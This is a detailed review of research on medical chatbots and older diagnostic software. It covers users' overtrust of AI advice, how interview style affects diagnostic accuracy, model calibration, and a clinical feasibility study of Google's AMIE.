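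The doctors' answers in this comparison may not have been their best. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that they came from an online forum, where doctors volunteer their time and may aim to be useful rather than thorough. A longer, more polished reply could be rated higher for its style. The result is therefore a poor measure of how AI compares with doctors, but the warning about readers still holds, because they gave inaccurate answers high ratings for validity and completeness.

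*Faithful or Just Plausible?*, a small study from 2026, found a similar pattern with newer chatbots. Five physicians and ten lay people rated replies to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians rated some chatbots better than others, while the lay people rated them all favourably. The lay people found ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians judged them more accurate and complete, but they put more trust in Gemini's more accurate replies. Both of these results are uncertain because there were only ten lay raters, mostly young and well educated. Still, the ChatGPT result suggests that the qualifications that make medical advice accurate can also make it harder to follow.

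*What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on chatbots that speak their replies, explains that lay people struggle with this task because they have no training in weighing one possible disease against another. They therefore have little independent basis for checking a recommendation.

People do not always believe everything a chatbot tells them. If participants in the Oxford experiment had done so, more of them would have listed the correct conditions that the models mentioned. People can trust a chatbot in general and still choose badly among the things it says, particularly when a reply contains several possibilities and does not make clear which one should determine what they do next.

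### Patients using chatbots over four weeks

Real patients can come back to a chatbot, try another one or ask a doctor about its advice. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients in China who did all of these things. Their conditions ranged from kidney stones and broken legs to cancer. The patients kept diaries of their consultations with chatbots and clinicians for four weeks, and the researchers then interviewed them. The patients used whichever chatbots they liked, most often Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese one.

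Of the 587 diary entries that recorded a consultation, 478 involved only a chatbot, 80 involved both a chatbot and a clinician, and 29 involved only a clinician. Patients asked chatbots whether they needed to see a doctor, what questions to raise at an appointment and what a doctor's explanation meant, and also used them for emotional support.

Some acted on the advice. Two chatbots told a woman with an ear problem that it was serious and that she needed an examination. "After hearing that, I immediately decided to go to the hospital," she wrote. A woman with thyroid cancer used a chatbot to compare three operations before choosing one. Another patient, whose doctor could not explain her fever, worked through a chatbot's list of possible causes and tried to rule them out on her own. She recovered without a definite diagnosis.

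A woman recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy asked a chatbot every day about food, sleep and exercise. Questions like hers are very different from a single decision about whether to go to hospital. A patient who already has a diagnosis can tell the chatbot what it is, and a doctor can correct bad advice at a follow-up appointment. The Oxford experiment therefore provides little evidence about this kind of use.

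The diaries do not show how often the advice was right. The researchers deliberately corrected nothing during the four weeks and analysed what patients experienced, not the accuracy of the replies. It is unclear whether the woman who hurried to hospital avoided serious harm or could have waited.

The participants were also unusually keen and capable users. Their average age was 25, 21 of the 25 were women, and nearly all had a degree. All had used a chatbot for health or well-being before the study, and the researchers excluded ten people whose diary entries were too brief or irrelevant. Patients earned $1.50 for each valid entry but nothing for a day without a consultation, which gave them a reason to consult a chatbot more often. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how often patients use chatbots. Older people or those with less experience of AI may also use them differently.

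## Whether the loss lies in the model or in the exchange

There are two main explanations for why models do worse in consultations than on written cases. One is that the model learned from tidy text and is brittle, so it does badly on messages that look little like a textbook case, such as "awful headache, can't work". The other is that the model is competent but the exchange fails, either because the model never gets the decisive fact or because the user does not follow its good advice.

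Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one part of a consultation and keeping the rest the same.

| Part that changes | Part that stays the same | Expected if the model is brittle | Expected if the exchange fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions, and so the facts obtained | The model | Little improvement, since the text is still messy | Large improvement |
| Whoever reads the conversation | The conversation | A more capable reader does much better | Every reader does badly |
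| The wording | The facts | The advice changes | The advice stays the same |
| How clearly the reply states the advice | The advice | Users decide as before | Users decide better |

The wording tests showed that some models are brittle and change their advice when only the tone or spacing changes. Most of those effects were smaller than the losses in Hx2Dx, where models also improved when given a transcript from a better interviewer. This suggests that missing facts contributed to the losses, but the patient in Hx2Dx was a language model. SymptomAI makes the first two comparisons in the table possible with people who described their own symptoms.

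### SymptomAI's five interview styles

Breda and colleagues recruited Fitbit users in the United States from June 2025 to April 2026. About 40,000 people enrolled, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast Google model from the 2024 generation. The versions differed only in their instructions.

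| Style | Instructions to the chatbot |
|---|---|
| User-led | Respond as usual, but only about health |
| Fixed questions | Ask a set list of questions that doctors use to take a history |
| Flexible questions | Cover the same topics, leaving out irrelevant ones |
| Free questions, running list | Choose the questions, and list five possible diagnoses at every turn |
| Free questions, final list | Choose the questions, and list the diagnoses only at the end |

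The set list covered where the symptoms were, when they began, how severe and frequent they were, what made them better or worse, other illnesses, risk factors and the effect on daily life. In all four model-led styles, the chatbot could ask at most two questions at a time.

Participants could report a diagnosis from a healthcare provider straight after the conversation or two weeks later, and 1,228 did. Three family physicians evaluated 517 of these cases. A list of five diagnoses counted as correct if it included the one the participant had reported.

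All four model-led styles beat the user-led chat. Combined accuracy was 75.6% for the two styles based on standard history questions and 71.4% for the two that let the model choose its own questions, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement over the user-led chat came from the model asking for more information before it finished.

The size of the gain is less clear. Breda and colleagues report that the model-led styles were on average 27.34% more accurate, but they don't state whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points, and they show each style's accuracy only in a chart. If the model-led styles averaged about 73.5%, the user-led chat scored about 46% on the percentage-point reading and about 58% on the relative one. The reported p-value, below 0.001, fits the percentage-point reading slightly better, because a gap between 58% and 73.5% would give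 a p-value of about 0.002 if the 517 cases were spread evenly over the five styles. This evidence is weak because the groups may have differed in size. Even on the relative reading, the gain is about 16 percentage points.

Some of that gain may have nothing to do with missing facts. User-led conversations did not always end with a list of diagnoses. For a later comparison, the researchers had a model read those conversations and write the missing lists, but they do not describe doing so for the main result. A user-led conversation could therefore have lost credit because the chatbot never listed five diagnoses. The researchers also removed some conversations before the physicians began: those with fewer than ten words from the user and those that Gemini judged too poor for any assessment. User-led chats probably produced more of these, so the comparison may leave out some of their worst failures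 and understate the gain.

### Different readers of the same conversation

Two of the three physicians read each conversation, with the chatbot's diagnoses hidden, and wrote their own lists of five diagnoses without using AI or a search engine. The third physician compared the three lists without knowing who had written them, and ranked the chatbot's list best in 53.3% of cases, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

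The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than the physicians'. When only one of the two lists contained the reported diagnosis, it was the chatbot's about 71% of the time (based on the published odds ratio of 2.47). The chatbot's advantage was largest in conversations where the physicians had little confidence in their own lists. Where they were confident, they did about as well as the chatbot.

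The conversations contained ordinary users' short answers and irrelevant symptoms, yet an older, fast model drew better conclusions from them than experienced doctors did. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of brittleness.

Breda and colleagues also gave the conversations to newer versions of Gemini and had another model mark the answers. Accuracy rose consistently but only slightly, whereas better questions had made a large difference without a change of model. Both results suggest that the main obstacle was what the conversations contained. The test could not show whether the newer models would also have asked better questions.

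Gemini's list included the right diagnosis for 91.5% of 50 vignettes written to test symptom checkers, but for only 72.6% of the 1,228 SymptomAI conversations. The conversations were much longer, averaging 748 words against 78 for the vignettes, but a long conversation can still miss the important facts that a vignette writer includes.

Part of that difference comes from the reference answers, though. Participants reported their own diagnoses, and some may have misunderstood or misremembered them, or been misdiagnosed. Such errors lower the measured accuracy of both the chatbot and the physicians, so they do not explain why the chatbot did better. Some participants already knew their diagnosis or had lived with the illness for years, and may have known which symptoms to mention. That would make the chatbot's measured accuracy higher than it would be for people with a new illness.

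Only 9% of those who completed a conversation reported a diagnosis. Breda and colleagues found that this group was similar to the rest in age and weight and fairly similar in its illnesses, but people who see a doctor and then answer a survey may differ in other ways. Fitbit users may also differ from the wider public. In a separate survey of 1,509 people from a general American panel, the model's list included the reported diagnosis 77.7% of the time. This is evidence that the model can interpret lay descriptions, but because those people answered a structured questionnaire, the survey did not test how well the model interviews.

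### Poor questioning as a failing of the model

If the exchange fails because the model never asks for the decisive fact, the model is at least partly at fault. A doctor who gave the student painkillers without asking how her headache began could not blame her for not mentioning it. Asking is part of the task, so the same failure can lie in both the model and the exchange.

One SymptomAI conversation shows how hard it can be to assign blame. A participant wrote only "Fatigue". The chatbot asked several questions at once, and the participant answered only "Headache". After another batch of questions, the participant added that the fatigue had lasted about a year. The chatbot then listed general causes, including thyroid disorders, and recommended seeing a doctor. The participant's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid. The participant gave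 very little information, but the chatbot also made its questions hard to answer and stopped asking them early.

The Oxford conversations show a similar weakness. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts assessed 12 of them with a method designed to judge how prospective medical students talk to patients. The experts rarely saw a model ask targeted questions at the right time. In one conversation, a model asked a user with stomach pain about food and stress before suggesting a cause, which the experts considered a good start. The user replied that the pain was bad, lasted up to an hour and followed big meals. These are typical signs of gallstones, but the model suggested indigestion and smaller meals without asking anything that would distinguish the two conditions. The sample was small, covered only two scenarios and included only the longest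 conversations, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

Newer models still have this problem in some situations. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a July 2026 experiment with three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Four scripted patients opened with vague, mostly harmless-sounding messages, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and revealed the danger later. The researchers ran each case with and without an instruction to ask the questions most likely to affect urgency before giving advice.

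They also ran two of the cases with a simulated patient who disclosed medical facts only when asked. In one, the patient was vomiting, had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to ketoacidosis. In the other, the patient had calf pain after a long car journey, which can be a sign of a blood clot.

| Behaviour | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gives home-care advice before the patient answers anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
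| First reply asks at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Model uncovers the car journey | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Model uncovers the diabetes | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The instruction changed the order of questions and advice but did not help the models find the diabetes. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, every model recognised the danger and recommended more urgent care. The models therefore had the medical knowledge but did not use it to choose their questions.

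This failure partly resembles brittleness. All three models asked questions and listed emergency signs without being told to when a patient wrote "chest hurt", but gave the usual advice for food poisoning when the message suggested it. Their response depended on what type of case it appeared to be, much as their answers to altered examination questions depended on familiar patterns. This can do more damage in a conversation, because a model that follows the wrong pattern may never obtain the fact that would correct the error.

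The experiment had four cases, one run per condition and no doctors for comparison, so it only shows that the problem exists. The models' final advice was also usually cautious. Still, the experiment suggests an advantage of a fixed list of questions. SymptomAI's list included a question for every participant about other medical conditions, with diabetes as an example, so a chatbot following it would not have to suspect diabetes before asking.

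### Whether a doctor would do better in the same chat

It would be unfair to call a model brittle just because it fails when information is missing, since doctors have the same problem. The physicians in SymptomAI did worse than the chatbot on the same conversations. However, they could not ask for missing information as they would in a clinic. The researchers asked them which crucial questions they would have added, but nobody put those questions to the participants. In their account of the study for Google, Breda and colleagues accept that clinicians who led the interview might have obtained different information.

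A fair comparison requires a doctor and a model to question the same kind of user through the same text chat, and the AMIE studies come closest to this. In the original study, AMIE and the physicians were about equally good at obtaining facts from actors. The preprint of that study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), adds that AMIE wrote more than the physicians, but the actors wrote a similar number of words in a similar number of turns with both. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested a later version of AMIE that can also interpret images. Actors played 105 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and a physician in each one, in random order.

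However, actors who have studied a role are not lay users. Studies with lay users or real patients have not put a doctor at the other end of the chat. In one of them, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients chatted with AMIE before their appointments.

| Study | Who described the symptoms | What doctors did |
|---|---|---|
| Original AMIE study | Actors | Questioned the same actors by text chat |
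| *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* | Actors | Questioned the same actors |
| Oxford experiment | Lay people with an invented illness | Wrote the scenarios and set the reference answers |
| Breda and colleagues | People with their own symptoms | Read finished conversations |
| *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* | Real patients | Did not use the same chat |

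No published study appears to have repeated the Oxford scenarios with each participant randomly connected to either a doctor or a model in an identical chat window. Such an experiment would be expensive, but it could show where the loss lies. If the doctors obtained the facts and the model did not, the model's questioning would be at fault. If both failed about equally often, the problem would lie in text chat or in what lay people can report.

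Text chat itself puts doctors at a disadvantage. In a pilot for *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), primary care physicians and AMIE consulted with actors in different formats, and software scored their history-taking.

| | Text | Audio | Video and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Physicians | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |

The physicians scored 20 points higher by audio than by text, while AMIE's score did not change. The pilot was small, and the confidence intervals for the physicians' two scores just overlap. But if the difference is real, a text-only comparison will make doctors look worse at taking a history than they are in ordinary practice. It would still be the right comparison for someone who can choose only between a chatbot and a doctor who answers by text.

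### How much better questioning can recover

Google's Wayfinding AI is a chatbot designed to ask users about their circumstances while answering their questions. It shows its own questions and its current answer in separate columns, so that users can still see the answer as they respond. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, people in the United States asked both Wayfinding AI and an ordinary chatbot their own health questions. The ordinary chatbot asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies, compared with 4.2% for Wayfinding AI.

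Users preferred Wayfinding AI in some respects, but had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, help in reaching their goal, or which one they would choose for a future search. The study recorded users' opinions and did not test whether the answers were medically correct. SymptomAI provides some evidence on correctness, because one of its two free-question styles was a variant of Wayfinding AI, and both did better than the user-led chat.

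Training can also improve how a model interviews, as it did for the small model trained on hospital notes. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) trained a model on simulated psychiatric interviews. Clinicians then played patients, and 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted each interview. The trained model scored higher for clinical skills than its base model, and the clinicians who played patients also rated it higher. Those clinicians knew what matters in a psychiatric history, so the model still needs testing with people who don't.

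Another option is to have one model conduct the interview and another make the diagnosis. Ravenda and colleagues suggest this because, in their transcript experiment, a better interviewer recovered some but not all of the other models' losses.

Questions can also only reveal what the patient knows. In the Hx2Dx interviews, the seven models averaged 51.3% on psychiatric cases and 51.6% on hormonal ones, but only 26.9% on lung diseases. Ravenda and colleagues point out that the decisive evidence about a lung disease often comes from a scan or a breathing test. The psychiatric figure comes from only 18 cases, but the explanation is plausible. It means that even an excellent interviewer will sometimes have to send the patient for a test.

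None of these fixes has been shown to make users more likely to act on good advice. SymptomAI scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what participants understood or did. In the Oxford experiment, participants named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models mentioned one. If better questions had raised the models' rate from 69% to the 95% they scored on complete scenarios, and that ratio had stayed the same, about 48% of participants would have named a relevant condition. That is almost the same as the 47% in the control group, who had no chatbot.

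## Comparison with earlier diagnostic software, and whether models signal doubt

Doctors and patients had diagnostic software for decades before chatbots. Each older program covered a fixed list of diseases or made a single kind of prediction, so its developers could say in advance what it did not cover. Nobody can say this in advance for a language model, so it matters more whether the model signals doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

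### INTERNIST-1

An expert system is a program that applies rules and ratings written by specialists. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes one of the best known, which took 15 person-years to build. Its developers listed the findings that can occur in each of more than 500 diseases and used their judgement to rate every link between a finding and a disease. The "evoking strength" (0 to 5) is how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the "frequency" (1 to 5) is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also has an "import" (1 to 5), which is how much it needs explaining in any patient.

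The program converts these ratings into points. The table scores alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, for an invented patient.

| Finding | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing alcoholism | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Typical protein clumps in a liver biopsy | Evoking strength 3 | +20 |
| No fever, though most such patients have one | Frequency 4 | −15 |
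| A rash that the disease does not explain | Import 3 (assumed) | −10 |
| Total | | +9 |

INTERNIST-1 diagnoses the leading disease if no rival explains the same findings, or if the disease is at least 90 points ahead of every such rival. Otherwise it asks more questions. If it runs out of useful questions, it lists the candidates in order and reports that it cannot decide between them.

Miller and colleagues tested the program on case conferences from the New England Journal of Medicine, the series later used to test o1-preview. They reviewed 42 cases and excluded 23 because a major diagnosis was missing from the program's list. The other 19 cases had 43 major diagnoses between them.

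| | Firm diagnoses that were right | Tentative diagnoses that were right | Major diagnoses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERNIST-1 | 17 of 22 | 8 of 14 | 25 of 43 |
| Hospital doctors | 23 of 31 | 5 of 10 | 28 of 43 |
| Expert discussants | 29 of 40 | 6 of 8 | 35 of 43 |

The program was right in 77% of its firm diagnoses and 57% of its tentative ones, so the distinction seems to have been somewhat informative, although the samples were small. But the 90-point rule depends only on how far a diagnosis leads its rivals, not on how well it fits the patient, so a patient whose disease was not on the list could receive a firm diagnosis of something else. The test excluded such patients, so it could not show how often this would happen.

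INTERNIST-1 also could not represent the order in which symptoms appeared or withdraw a firm diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it.

### The 1994 comparison

By the 1990s, companies were selling diagnostic programs to doctors. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994), by Eta Berner and colleagues, compared DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-1. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients, and the researchers entered the facts using each program's own vocabulary.

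Earlier diagnostic programs included the correct diagnosis in their list of suggestions in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. The rate was only about 35% to 45% when just the first five or ten suggestions counted, according to *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*. Most suggestions were irrelevant, and the programs missed more than half of the diagnoses that experts thought reasonable. However, each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered. These could help a doctor who can ignore the rest of the list, but not a patient. *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, an editorial by Kassirer (1994), gave the programs a C.

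*Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996) further analysed the same 105 cases. All four programs were more likely to list the correct diagnosis if the disease was in their knowledge base, so developers could predict many of the failures by checking which diseases were included.

### Online symptom checkers

Symptom checkers brought diagnostic software to the public. In 2015 Semigran and colleagues tested 23 of them on 45 vignettes, 15 at each of three levels of urgency. Later researchers reused the vignettes, so results can be compared over time.

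*Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* compared 91 American adults with 15 symptom checkers on written patient cases. The adults chose the right level of urgency 60.9% of the time, and the symptom checkers averaged 58%. The symptom checkers were better at recognising emergencies, at 80.6% compared with about 67% for the adults.

*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* repeated the test in 2020 with 22 symptom checkers. Median accuracy was 55.8%, no better than the 59.1% found in 2015. The newer ones were less cautious and missed more than 40% of the emergencies.

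Symptom checkers differ widely in accuracy, which averages don't show. In Kopka and colleagues' review of 19 studies, the accuracy of individual products ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%. Symptomate alone ranged from 11.5% to 77.8%, depending on the study. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested one product on real cases that had been reported to regulators because people had triaged them incorrectly, and the product was right in 91% of them.

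### The Epic sepsis model

Some narrow programs learn from patient records instead of relying on experts' ratings. Epic, which sells electronic health records to hospitals, developed a model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three American health systems. The model continually scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model ranked the first as higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83% on the same measure. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), and about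 one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

Part of the drop may come from a different definition of sepsis. Whatever the cause, the model kept producing scores at the new hospital, and a nurse could not have told from the scores that they were less reliable there. A narrow program can therefore also fail without warning, even at the task it was built for.

### Old and new software on the same cases

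In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025), Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues compared DXplain with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases. DXplain is now in its fifth decade and covers more than 2,680 diseases. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses per case. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had published the cases, so the language models are unlikely to have memorised them.

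| Correct diagnosis | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, without laboratory results | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| Listed, with laboratory results | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| In the first five, with laboratory results | 39% | 36% | 22% |

DXplain did best in every row, but with so few cases, none of the differences was statistically significant. Feldman and colleagues work at the laboratory that develops DXplain, and both language models date from early 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of software is better today. All 36 diseases were on DXplain's list, so the study could not test how the programs handle diseases outside it.

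The language models received the case as written. For DXplain, physicians had to pick out the findings, and two researchers then translated them into the program's vocabulary. Three physicians marked the findings they thought relevant to the diagnosis, but only about a fifth of the marked findings were chosen by all three. When laboratory results were available, DXplain did somewhat better with all the findings than with only those judged relevant, so a doctor's selection can remove useful evidence.

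*The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) tested advice on urgency using 45 real posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms. Twelve symptom checkers, five language models from 2023 and 198 lay people assessed the posts. The table shows how often each group chose the right level of urgency.

| Reference answer | Symptom checkers | Language models | Lay people |
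|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency (2 cases) | 75.0% | 50.0% | 78.6% |
| See a doctor (30 cases) | 76.4% | 95.3% | 73.2% |
| Self-care (13 cases) | 46.8% | 6.2% | 34.6% |
| All cases | 67.8% | 67.6% | 62.4% |

The language models' overall score is less impressive than it looks because they recommended seeing a doctor in almost every case. That was the right answer in 30 of the 45 cases, so a program that always gave it would score 66.7%. The symptom checkers distinguished better between levels of urgency. However, two students entered each case into the symptom checkers, and the researchers counted the case as solved if either student got the right answer. A patient using the software alone could not rely on a second person's attempt.

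Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave these 45 cases to 22 models, ten times each, in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*. As in the earlier comparison of 16 ChatGPT models, newer models were no better overall, and o1-mini was again the best, at 74%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was correct in about 52% of its 450 answers, and 216 of its 217 errors were too urgent. At most 130 of those 216 could have been in self-care cases, because only 130 of its answers concerned such cases. In the other 86 or more, it must have sent patients to emergency care when an ordinary appointment would have been enough.

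### Measuring whether confidence means anything

A doctor can work with an imperfect system if its confidence shows which answers to check. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
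| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 points |

The model is overconfident at both levels. Researchers often report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. For this model, the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 points. Researchers may also count confident errors. This model gave 15 wrong answers with 90% confidence, and a user is most likely to accept those.

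Besides being well calibrated, a model's confidence must be lower for wrong answers than for right ones to be useful. The model above was right 65 times in 100. If it had stated 65% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped anyone find the 35 mistakes.

### Self-assessment and declining to answer

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and had them state their confidence. GPT-5 was right 82% to 84% of the time and slightly underconfident on average. The other models, including GPT-4o, were overconfident. The result for GPT-5 is encouraging, but its average gap between confidence and accuracy would have been similarly small if it had stated about 80% confidence in every answer, right or wrong.

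The researchers also added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete, and accuracy barely changed. They interpret the models' steady confidence as a failure to recognize uncertainty. However, the warnings removed no facts from the questions, so a model that had enough information without them still had enough with them.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models varied widely in how often they chose it, and some kept selecting wrong answers with high confidence. Choosing a wrong treatment is clearly worse than declining to choose. But the new option was not quite true, because the description of the patient was still complete and only the right answer was missing. A model that could work out the right answer might reasonably not choose the new option.

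*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) used MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 questions, to test whether models adjust their confidence, recognise gaps in their knowledge and identify questions that cannot be answered. It found significant weaknesses in all three, despite the models' high examination scores. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis that includes GPT-5.5, argues that these are separate abilities. For example, a model might be less confident when it is wrong but still fail to detect that the right option is missing.

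The evidence from triage is less favourable to recent models than GPT-5's average on examination questions. In the psychiatric study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 15 chatbots almost always reported high confidence, including in every emergency they missed. Newer models are also not always more willing to decline to answer. When researchers removed essential images from questions, GPT-5 usually guessed where GPT-4o had declined.

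Asking the same question several times is another way to look for doubt, because an unsure model may give different answers. This did not work for every model that Kopka, He and Feufel tested. On 20 of the 45 cases, o4-mini-high was right in some attempts and wrong in others, which could have warned a user to be careful. GPT-4.5 was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times on every case, so its consistency was no evidence that it was correct.

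Training can make models' stated confidence more useful. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained two models that interpret medical images to state confidence that matches their accuracy, and withheld their recommendations when confidence was low. On a hard test where the models were right only about 20% of the time, wrong recommendations fell from 76 to 25 per 100 patients for MedGemma, and from 80 to 20 for Qwen2-VL. The benefit also depends on how many correct recommendations were kept, since a model that never answers makes no mistakes. But because about four in five of the original recommendations were wrong, withholding most of them was probably the right choice.

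### How each kind of system fails

General language models handle varied cases better than earlier diagnostic software. They can take account of the order of events and name diseases that developers did not list in advance. Miller and colleagues had to exclude more than half of their cases because the diseases were missing from the software's list, while Brodeur and colleagues needed no such list to test o1-preview on the same series. In the review of 19 studies, accuracy in judging urgency also varied much less among language models than among symptom checkers.

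Failures are easier to predict in the older expert systems than in language models, mainly for their developers. Miller and colleagues estimated that INTERNIST-1 covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a patient has three of these diagnoses, the chance that the program covers all three is at most about 42% (0.75³), so the developers could expect many failures before testing it on any cases. No comparable calculation exists for a language model.

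Developers can also trace an expert system's mistakes to their causes. DXplain never listed the correct diagnosis in nine of the 36 cases, and Feldman and colleagues could explain why. One patient had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, like the student with the sudden headache, but had no classic signs, a two-week history and a CT scan reported as normal. Another had a tear in the aorta and three weeks of chest pain, and DXplain's weights counted the duration too heavily against the diagnosis. Both presentations were atypical, but the second failure came from a weight that the developers can change. A language model has no single weight for the duration of chest pain, and the explanation it writes may not give the real reason for its answer.

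The two kinds of software also miss different cases. At least one language model listed the correct diagnosis in six of the nine cases that DXplain missed, so together the three systems listed it in 33 of 36. Feldman and colleagues suggest using each kind to check the other. A doctor who combined the lists would have up to 75 suggestions per patient to sort through, and the language models' confidence would be little help in deciding which to take seriously.

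## Models that interview real patients

If a model's confidence doesn't reliably show when it is wrong, a person has to catch its mistakes. When models have interviewed real patients, that person has usually been a doctor, who watched the conversation or saw the patient afterwards.

The most detailed results on accuracy come from *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, published in March 2026. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested AMIE at one of the hospital's primary care practices in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults described their problem to AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent but non-emergency appointment. AMIE gave each patient a list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary. Most of the clinicians were physicians, and a few were nurse practitioners.

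### How AMIE conducts an interview

The version of AMIE that outperformed physicians in tests with patient actors had special medical training. The clinic version used general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models without that training and relied on instructions for its method. The researchers refined those instructions using comments from clinicians and practice conversations with simulated patients.

Like the earlier version, the clinic version keeps running notes on the patient, the possible diagnoses and the missing facts. It also drafts a plan for tests and treatment. The conversation has five phases.

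| Phase | What AMIE does |
|---|---|
| Intake | Asks for basic details and the main complaint |
| History | Chooses questions based on its current hypotheses and the missing facts |
| Checking the diagnosis | Asks questions that distinguish between the remaining diagnoses, then summarises the facts so that the patient can correct them |
| Assessment | Presents possible diagnoses and next steps as topics to raise with the clinician |
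| Closing | Checks that the patient has understood, answers questions and sometimes revises the assessment |

The third phase is a sensible precaution against anchoring and premature closure, but it did not always work. In conversations that ended with the right diagnosis, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses was more accurate from the first turn and improved with further questions. In the other conversations, further questions did not improve the list, yet AMIE's confidence grew by a similar amount.

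### Accuracy after eight weeks

Of the 100 patients, 98 attended their appointments. Eight weeks later, three physicians read each patient's records, including test results and specialists' notes, and decided on the final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Two of them then checked whether the list contained that diagnosis or a very similar one.

| Diagnoses counted | Patients with a correct diagnosis | Top-k accuracy |
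|---|---|---|
| First only | 55 of 98 | 56% |
| First three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| First seven | 88 of 98 | 90% |

These reference answers are more reliable than those in SymptomAI, where participants reported their own diagnoses, but no test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. Many urgent complaints clear up on their own, so nobody finds out whether the clinician's first judgement was right. The clinician may also have read AMIE's list before making that judgement, and the list could have influenced the diagnosis they recorded. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these 52 patients, but it was still high for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, so the clinicians' access to the list cannot explain the whole result.

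After 50 conversations, the researchers also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. They expected little loss of quality. The accuracy figures are averages over both models, and with about 50 patients for each, even a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points between the models could easily be due to chance.

### The comparison with clinicians

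Eight physicians, three per case, rated the diagnoses and plans without being told which came from AMIE and which from the clinicians. The researchers had cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length, usually by shortening AMIE's, and put the plans into a common format.

The raters found no significant difference between the model and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe their plans were. They judged the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective. The study was too small to rule out modest differences on the other measures.

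The attempt to hide the source from the raters was only partly successful. They guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Any bias for or against AI could therefore have affected some of the ratings.

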